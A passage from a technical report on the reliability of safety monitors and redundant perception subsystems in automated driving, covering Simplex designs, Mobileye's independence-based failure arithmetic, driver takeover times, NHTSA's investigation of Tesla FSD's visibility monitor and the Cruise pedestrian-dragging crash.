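Other monitors apply rules to the output. The one in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tracks objects over time. In one test, it raised an alarm when a pedestrian close to the car disappeared from the detected objects without leaving the monitored area. In 100 difficult scenarios, the base system failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (94%). With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but it has nothing to track if the base system misses someone from the start.

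When nobody can write a suitable rule, a second network can learn to be the monitor. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a classifier of speed-limit signs. They added five levels of haze and five of blur to the test images, in every combination, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 resulting sets. Each set got one of three labels:

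- accuracy above 70%: drive normally
- accuracy from 40% to 70%: limit the speed
- accuracy below 40%: stop, or hand over to a person

They then trained a network to predict the label from a single image, and it was right 92% of the time. The monitor recognises conditions in which errors are common, not individual errors, so that figure is not a detection rate. The classifier may misread up to 30% of signs under the "drive normally" label, and the monitor raises no alarm for any of those mistakes.

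### Simplex: a simple controller that takes over

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, adds a fallback to the monitor. A complex controller runs the system, and the monitor checks whether each action it proposes would keep the system within a set of safe states. If not, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a version for obstacle detection, Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a conventional program with no learned parts. Geometry guarantees that the program will detect any obstacle of height y at distance x if

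y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. From this the designers can calculate a speed below which the car always has room to stop. If the learned software misses an obstacle within that range, the safety layer brakes to a full stop.

The guarantee makes the car cautious. In one simulated test, Bansal and colleagues put an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no direct danger, and made the learned software miss it. With Perception Simplex, the car finished its route in only one run out of ten because the safety layer kept braking for the obstacle. Their new design, Synergistic Simplex, lets the safety layer use the lane positions detected by the learned software, so the car only eases off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane. With this design, it finished seven runs out of ten. In a second test, the obstacle stood in the car's own lane. The car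 hit it in all ten runs with the learned software alone, but stopped every time with either Simplex design.

For missed obstacles, d is proven to be 100%, provided that the obstacles are stationary, the sensors work and the lane detection is correct. The proof gives no detection rate for other situations. Because the two layers share lane information, a lane error can cause both to fail. Suppose that the learned software gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone makes the car act unsafely, f₂ the same probability for the obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new design. They accept this extra risk to reduce needless stops, and they exclude such double errors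 from the guarantee.

### The cost of false alarms

Most of the alarms from a good monitor can be false. If f is the false alarm rate, the share of correct cases that raise an alarm, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a base system fails in 1% of cases, and a monitor detects 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the correct cases. In 10,000 cases, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 correct cases. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

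A more reliable base system lowers the proportion of alarms that are real. If the system fails in 0.1% of cases and the monitor's two rates stay the same, there are 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% are real. Vardal and colleagues warn that frequent false warnings can lead people to ignore a monitor or switch it off. If the people in the first example dismissed a fifth of the alarms without looking, only 72 of the 90 detected failures would reach the fallback.

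Raising the alarm threshold leaves fewer alarms to handle but also lowers d. In Gogulapati's results, raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 90% halves the alarms and nearly triples the undetected errors, from 98 to 281.

### How well monitors do in tests

Early results were poor. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets that contained new classes, noise, sensor faults, changed conditions or deliberate attacks. One monitor examined the input image, one the network's internal activity and one its output. The team concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Results also varied widely between conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the monitor of input images scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy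 fog. On familiar traffic signs, adding any of the monitors cut the whole system's score from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. The base network in these tests was small and old-fashioned. The benchmark also graded the monitors mainly on spotting unfamiliar images, a measure that Ferreira and Guiochet criticised a year later as co-authors of Guérin's paper.

Recent monitors do better than chance, though not reliably. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven of them on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, ranged from 0.51 to 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. The FIPER monitor reached 0.80 on the cubes but only 0.51 on the cloth. The paper's own monitor was best or joint best on all three tasks, with 0.71 on cloth, 0.90 on plates and 0.80 on cubes. *Progress Probes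 $P^2$* (2026) compares monitors on 600 simulated robot runs, including tasks absent from the monitors' training. The monitors that read the control model's internal activity generally did best.

A balanced accuracy score can't be used directly in the reliability formula because it doesn't determine the detection rate. A score of 0.90 could mean that the monitor detects 80% of failures with no false alarms, or all of them with false alarms in 20% of successful runs. The variation between tasks is a more serious problem, because the detection rate on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

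### When the base system changes, so does the detection rate

A monitor's detection rate can change even if the monitor and the task stay the same. It falls when an upgrade to the system removes only failures that the monitor would have caught, as in the earlier example of a halved failure rate. An assessor who keeps using the old rate will then underestimate the number of undetected failures. Suppose a system fails in 100 of 10,000 cases, and its monitor catches the 80 obvious failures but misses the 20 subtle ones. An upgrade removes 75 of the obvious failures, leaving 25 failures in all. Using the old miss rate of 20%, the assessor would expect 5 undetected failures, but there are still 20.

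Ordinary development could easily produce this pattern. Engineers can only fix failures they know about, and the monitor's alarms are a convenient list of them. If they train each new version on the cases that raised alarms in the last one, they remove the detectable failures first.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and paired each with the same monitor, a conventional program that used LiDAR to track objects ahead and triggered emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

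Every scenario first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same driving decisions with the monitor on, and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented. This corresponds to c in the formula because the monitor had to both notice the danger and avoid the crash.

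The fifth version was the safest driver on its own, followed by the second. The table shows how the figures changed from the second version to the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
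| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The better driver made the monitored car less safe at every level of traffic. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the driver crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones that braking did not prevent.

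An assessor could measure the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent with the second version, then multiply that share by the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor. This would predict an average of 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the 0.174 that occurred in the simulation. Terrosi and colleagues call the hope of assessing the two parts separately "illusory".

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real one, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The simulated monitor could not cause accidents, whereas a real car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Further training did not always make the monitored car less safe. With the monitor on, the fifth version was safer than the first at every level of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without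 claiming that it is common. They conclude that developers need to test the learned system and its monitor together after every change to the learned system, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

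## How driving claims multiply the failure rates of separate sensor subsystems

Multiplying failure rates appeals to companies that build driverless cars because it seems to make joint testing unnecessary. If a car perceives the road through several subsystems, each with its own sensors, the company can show that each subsystem is fairly reliable and then argue that they will almost never fail together. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published the clearest version of this argument.

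### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the chance of a fatal accident in an hour of human driving at 10⁻⁶. They assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, so they set a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take more than a billion hours, which they equate to a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

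Their solution splits perception into three subsystems that use different technologies, such as camera, radar and LiDAR. Each subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car can make two kinds of safety-critical mistake. It can fail to recognize a real danger (a miss) or treat a harmless situation as dangerous (a ghost), which can lead to needless hard braking.

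Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume that the subsystems fail completely independently. They use a weaker condition, which they call "one side c-approximate independent":

P(A and B both fail) ≤ k × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

This report calls the constant k instead of its original name, c, to avoid confusion with fallback coverage. If k is 1, joint failures are no more common than they would be if the subsystems failed independently. A larger k allows more joint failures.

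The majority misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, any given pair misses together with probability at most kp². There are three pairs, so the probability that the vote misses is at most 3kp². The same reasoning gives 3kp² for ghosts, and the total is:

probability of a safety-critical mistake ≤ 6kp²

With k = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, this comes to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which just meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that engineers can test each subsystem separately on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

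In this scheme, a subsystem doesn't have to recognise its own failure, because the other two outvote it. A mistake passes the vote only when a second subsystem makes the same mistake, so the safety of the vote depends on k.

### How much overlap the target allows

At p = 10⁻⁵, the bound meets the target only if 6k × 10⁻¹⁰ is at most 10⁻⁹, so k can be at most about 1.7. This means that when one subsystem fails, the probability that another fails with it must be no more than about 1 in 60,000. If two subsystems always fail together, k is 1/p, or 100,000.

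Mild clustering of failures is enough to exceed the limit. Suppose that half of each subsystem's mistakes fall in the same 1% of hours, perhaps those with heavy snow, and that the subsystems otherwise fail independently. Then k is about 25 and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, fifteen times the target. If only the camera and the LiDAR share these bad hours, the bound is still more than five times the target.

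The target allows each pair of subsystems to share a miss, or a ghost, only about once in 6 billion hours. Measuring k directly to confirm this for even one pair would take several times the billion hours of driving that the method was supposed to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small k, but no measured value.

The figure of 10⁵ hours is also slightly optimistic. After 10⁵ hours without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident only that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the bound to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ even if k is 1. Bringing the bound below the target takes about 230,000 failure-free hours per subsystem, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about k.

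A less demanding target would allow the subsystems' failures to overlap much more. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask for a failure rate at least as good as human statistics and, separately, for the elimination of unreasonable risk. If the target were the human rate of one fatal accident in a million hours, k could be as high as about 1,700, which would allow two subsystems to share 1.7% of their failures. But a direct test would then take on the order of a million hours, so testing the subsystems separately would reduce the driving needed by a factor of only about 10, instead of 10,000.

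### Two subsystems of 10,000 hours each

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) multiplies the failure rates of two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and LiDAR. Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, measures reliability by mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time per failure. Human drivers have an injury accident about once every 50,000 hours. A million cars with an MTBF of a million hours would together have an accident every hour. Weast thinks society might not accept that, so the goal is an MTBF of 10 million hours.

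Weast says each subsystem needs an MTBF of only 10,000 hours. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, for an MTBF of 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times the human figure of 50,000 hours. Weast also equates 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour with 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million. Neither error changes the main result of 100 million hours, which is ten times the goal.

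The table shows how the result changes if the failures overlap more than they would by chance.

| Share of one subsystem's failures on which the other also fails | MTBF of the pair, in hours | Multiple of the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independence) | 100 million | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 200 |
| 1% | 1 million | 20 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.2 |

Meeting the goal requires an overlap of at most one failure in 1,000. An overlap of 1% is ten times too high, and the fleet would again have an accident every hour. To check the overlap directly, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of one subsystem without the other failing during any of them. At 10,000 hours per failure, that would take 30 million hours.

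The figure of 100 million hours also depends on using an hour as the unit of time. Weast describes both subsystems failing "at exactly the same time", but 10⁻⁸ is the chance that both fail in the same hour. If each failure lasts one second and the calculation uses seconds instead, independence gives an MTBF of about 360 billion hours. Using an hour is therefore cautious for independent failures, but no choice of unit accounts for a shared cause that makes both subsystems fail at the same moment.

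Two subsystems also can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. A car that brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it brakes for every false detection by either. Weast treats needless braking as a matter of comfort if the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count it as a possible cause of accidents.

### What separate tallies leave out

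*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In one introductory example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a LiDAR and a radar) detect a pedestrian. The example uses numbers chosen for clarity. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, sensor A misses none, sensor B misses one and sensor C misses two.

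To allow for chance, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote misses 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the vote as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters as testing the sensors separately.

The three tallies do not show whether the pedestrian that B missed was one of the two that C missed. If it was, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters, and the same estimation method gives a failure rate of 2/1002, about 180 times the figure calculated from the separate tallies. If it was not, the vote never failed, and the estimate is 1/1002. This is still about 90 times the calculated figure, and the whole difference comes from assuming independence. Werling and colleagues make that assumption because the sensors work differently,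 but only for a "first analysis", and their framework includes a separate step for analysing dependent performance.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. It doesn't work when three subsystems each predict where the lane is, because they may give three different answers. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides, propose a scheme with three roles:

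- The Primary predicts where the lane is.
- The Guardian checks whether the Primary's prediction is valid.
- The Fallback makes its own prediction.

The car uses the Primary's prediction if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's otherwise. The Primary is thus the base system and the Guardian its monitor. The scheme survives any single failure, but each possible pair of failures defeats it:

- Primary and Guardian: the Guardian accepts a wrong prediction.
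- Primary and Fallback: the Guardian correctly rejects a wrong prediction, but the replacement is wrong too.
- Guardian and Fallback: the Guardian rejects a correct prediction, and the car uses a wrong one instead.

If each part fails independently with probability ε, the combined system fails with probability about 3ε², the same as a majority vote. The slides give one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of ε. The combined system would then fail about once in 330,000 hours.

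The basic formula, p × (1 − c), covers only cases in which the base system fails, so it leaves out the joint failure of Guardian and Fallback. In Mobileye's scheme, a false alarm by the Guardian replaces a correct prediction with the Fallback's, which may be wrong. A full calculation therefore also has to include the Fallback's failure rate on false alarms.

Independence also implies that the Guardian misses only one in 1,000 of the Primary's errors. If it misses one in 100, the car accepts a wrong prediction about once in 100,000 hours, more than three times as often as the whole scheme is supposed to fail.

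### Reasons to expect nearly independent failures

Mobileye's case for near-independence rests partly on physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather, which affects cameras, but that metal objects can disrupt radar and generally do not affect cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but the researchers expect that the camera might miss an object, while the LiDAR might report a nonexistent one because its light reflects off particles in the air. Their definition of a joint failure excludes cases where one sensor misses an object and the other reports a nonexistent one. They also expect a LiDAR affected by fog to make the car drive slowly, which would make a needless stop less dangerous.

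This is a serious argument because it identifies a weakness of each sensor and addresses the most obvious condition that two of them share. It makes a very large k unlikely for the causes it covers. But the target requires k below 1.7, which a qualitative argument cannot establish. If dense fog even rarely makes the LiDAR miss the same pedestrian as the camera, the pair could exceed the limit of one shared failure in 60,000.

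The company's other reason is that it develops the subsystems separately. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives with cameras alone and one that drives with radar and LiDAR alone. Each builds a complete model of its surroundings. The more common approach, sensor fusion, combines the data from all the sensors into a single model, so a mistake in that model can affect everything the car does. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, comparing the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

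Within each subsystem, Mobileye also uses different algorithms for the same task. For example, one camera program recognises vehicles by their appearance, and another locates them by triangulating between several cameras. In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye says that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. It therefore expects to validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions.

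Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz add a mathematical argument for training the subsystems separately. In their simplified model, each of three sensors is wrong with a small probability ε, and the camera's data are much harder to learn from than the other sensors' data. Training one network per sensor and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three sensors quickly learns to use the easy ones, but its error then stays at ε for a long time. If ε is one in 1,000, it stays there for about 1,000 times as long as it takes to learn the camera's task alone. The theorem supports separate training if the sensors' errors are independent, but it can't show that they are, because the model assumes independence.

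Separate development prevents a bug in one subsystem from spreading to the other. But some cases are hard for both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A child partly hidden behind a parked van leaves little for either a camera or a LiDAR to detect. Mobileye's two subsystems also share a set of safe-driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which determines how much distance the car keeps. If those rules set too low a value for how hard the car in front can brake, both subsystems may classify the same unsafe gap as safe.

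### Tests with neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, investigated how much overlap to expect when the subsystems are neural networks. They measured it with the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 if two networks' errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two subsystems with the same small failure rate p:

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²

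The first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. Because k is roughly 1 + ρ/p, the 2017 target requires a correlation of at most about 0.000007. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes k about 1,000.

In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable scenario, testing a whole perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 between them, the figure would be 37 billion. The researchers also found that proving the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the direct test.

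They then measured the correlation on two simple tasks, recognising handwritten letters and sorting small photographs into ten classes. They trained pairs of networks and varied whether each pair shared training data, architecture and the method of setting initial weights. The table shows the correlations.

| Training data | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
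| Separate images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. With separate training data, each letter-reading network misread about 10% of images overall, but the measured correlation implies that it misread about 62% of the images that the other network got wrong.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training the networks to avoid each other's errors. A mild version improved the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, with a correlation of around 0.5. Pushing the correlation below 0.3 cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

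Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In another experiment, five networks each received views of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. A majority of the five networks was right on 82% of the digits, compared with the 90% expected if their errors were independent.

These results support Mobileye's view that subsystems should have different inputs, because different inputs reduced the correlation far more than a different architecture did. The remaining correlation was tens of thousands of times higher than the 2017 target allows. However, the networks were small and often wrong, and five views of a digit differ much less than a camera image and a radar signal do. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. The experiments show that claims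 of independence need evidence, but they do not provide an estimate of k for a real car.

### Shared causes in four designs

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. One has three channels that vote. The other three, like Mobileye's scheme, combine a main driving system, a monitor and a fallback. In two of them, a monitor also checks the fallback's output. In the third, AD-EYE, nothing checks the fallback, as in the design on Mobileye's slides.

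The model gives complex components, such as driving systems and monitors, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. In the baseline, 87.5% of this rate comes from failures of individual components and 12.5% from common-cause failures, which disable two or more components at once. The model gives simple components, such as the voters, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumes they fail only individually. The researchers based these values on preliminary estimates and guidelines from an industry working group and did not check the results against real vehicles.

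Drago and colleagues varied the individual share from 80% to 95%. The ranking of the designs by average time to failure stayed the same, and each design's chance of ending in a safe stop instead of an unsafe state barely changed. The average time to failure was longer when more of the failures had a common cause. This can happen because the model counts a safe stop as a failure too. If three components each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after about 33,000 hours when they fail separately, but after 100,000 hours when they always fail together.

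These results do not mean that engineers can ignore common causes. The researchers never set the common-cause share to zero, so they did not compare any design with a version whose failures are fully independent. The model also includes no repairs, so a failed component stays failed and can combine with a second failure thousands of hours later.

In a rough calculation for three complex components at the baseline rates, the chance that at least two fail individually over 35,000 hours without repair is about 17%, compared with about 4% for a common-cause failure. On a two-hour trip that starts with all three working, the chance that two fail individually is about one in a billion, compared with 2.5 in a million for a common-cause failure.

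## Cars that must notice a problem and hand over

A majority vote can overrule a subsystem that gives no sign of being wrong. Most cars with driving automation have no such vote, so a person has to take over when the software can't handle a situation. Either the car or the driver must notice the problem early enough to act.

### Who has to notice, at each level of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels differ in how much the car does, and also in who has to notice a problem and who has to respond.

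| Level | What the automation does | Who must notice a problem | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver, who watches the road throughout | Driver, immediately |
| 3 | All the driving, under set conditions | The system, which asks the driver to take over | Driver, when asked |
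| 4 | All the driving, under set conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system |

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 does not require the car to detect its own failures, so the detection rate d depends on the driver. At Level 3, as in BMW's "eyes-off" system for motorway traffic jams, the driver may look away, and the car has to alert the driver early enough for them to take over. The driver must still react to an obvious breakdown, such as collapsed suspension, without waiting for an alert. A Level 4 car has to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop, without anyone's help.

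Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Tesla (2026) quotes the standard's rule that the driver decides when to engage and disengage such a system. Although the rule leaves this decision to the driver, it still matters whether FSD recognises its own failures, because a driver can't see how well the cameras are working, and the car may keep steering smoothly after it has stopped detecting the vehicle ahead.

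### A handover takes time

A handover that starts with the car has five moments: a dangerous condition appears, the car detects it, the car alerts the driver, the driver responds, and the car is safe. It succeeds only if

detection time + alert delay + driver's response time + time to make the car safe ≤ time available

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop. If the car takes 1 second to detect the problem and another 0.5 seconds to sound an alert, it has covered 45 metres, which leaves the driver about 2.7 seconds to start braking. A driver who brakes after 2 seconds stops with 20 metres to spare, but one who takes 3 seconds hits the vehicle at about 39 km/h.

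If detection takes 3 seconds instead of 1, the driver has only 0.7 seconds left, which is too short for almost anyone to take over, even though the alert is correct. An assessor who counts every alert that precedes a crash will therefore overestimate d, which includes only failures noticed in time to act.

### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's FSD detects when its cameras have a poor view. FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" meant to detect a poor view and warn the driver.

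NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By the time the agency closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the allegation. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the alleged defect is that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

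The evaluation counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor missed the problem or warned too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

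When the system loses track of a vehicle and the alert is late or missing, both the base system and its monitor have failed, and a poor camera image could plausibly cause both failures. But the crashes alone are not enough to calculate the monitor's detection rate, because they exclude drives on which the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver took over without incident. The list of crashes may also be incomplete, since NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

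Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after reporting a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, so the other six would still have happened. Nine crashes are too few to predict how much the update would help in general, but they give little reason to assume that d is now close to 1.

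NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). In its opening summary, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated monitor and plans to examine six more recent incidents.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions of reduced visibility, if any, "the system cannot recognize" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A car cannot report these conditions on the road, but its manufacturer can look for them afterwards, for instance by labelling recordings of fog and glare and checking where the monitor gave no warning. The resulting list would still leave out conditions that nobody had recorded or labelled.

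NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency requests counts of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, and asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused more misses. An assessor could use these counts to calculate both d and the false alarm rate, at least for Tesla's test data.

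The agency also asks about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and remove its chime. This could make drivers slower to respond, although it might also make false alerts less annoying.

Much of Tesla's defence is not public. In 2025 the company requested confidentiality for an entire response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its California filing, which is about ride-hailing rules rather than this investigation, Tesla states that a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident with FSD engaged. Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the company's safety statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation. Even if the figure is right, it describes FSD and its driver together, averaged over all conditions, so the car could still fail to warn its driver in glare.

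Tesla's public statements may also affect how closely drivers watch. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but in its letter NHTSA asks the company to explain 15 statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), but the answer about conditions the system cannot recognise was still due on 12 August.

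### How well drivers take over

In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for data on driver reaction times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. In the braking example above, the average driver would only just stop in time. Drivers responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They responded faster to sounds or vibrations than to a visual alert alone, which is a reason to ask how Tesla's removal of the chime affected reaction times.

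An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour when nothing urgent was happening. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers would probably hurry more in an emergency, but a Level 3 system that allows ten seconds for every handover would still rely on a response time that some people in this experiment did not meet.

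Those times are measured from the car's request to take over. At Level 2 there may be no request, and the driver has to realise that the car is not going to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes behind another car, which then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Instructions had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act, which a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected.

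Drivers can also become less attentive as they gain experience with automation. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, filmed volunteers driving cars with partial automation in everyday traffic. After a month with a Volvo system that both steered and controlled speed, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The study had only about ten drivers per car model.

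Neither experiment compared a better and a worse version of the same system, so they are only indirect evidence that attention falls as reliability rises. But the effect would not need to be large to matter. Suppose a system fails 100 times in a million kilometres and its drivers miss 10% of those failures, or 10 in total. If an upgrade halves the failures to 50 but drivers relax and miss 25% of them, they miss 12.5. Clinicians who come to rely on a diagnostic model could cancel out its improvements in the same way.

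### The Cruise crash: a fallback that caused harm

A driverless car doesn't rely on a human driver to stay attentive, but it has to choose a safe response itself. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

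Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the robotaxi's software had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It also misjudged the woman's location and the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

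These mistakes mattered because the taxi chose its response according to the kind of collision. Cruise explains in its recall filing that the cars would pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. If a person was low on the ground in the car's path, the software could choose to pull over when it should have stayed still. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

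The taxi detected that something had happened and started its fallback promptly, but the fallback made the injury worse. The formula p × (1 − c) counts a failure that the fallback makes worse the same as one it leaves uncorrected. A safety case for a car that stops itself needs a separate estimate of how often the stop would hurt someone. Making every car stay where it is would not avoid the problem, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can also be dangerous.

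### The San Francisco power cut: too many requests at once

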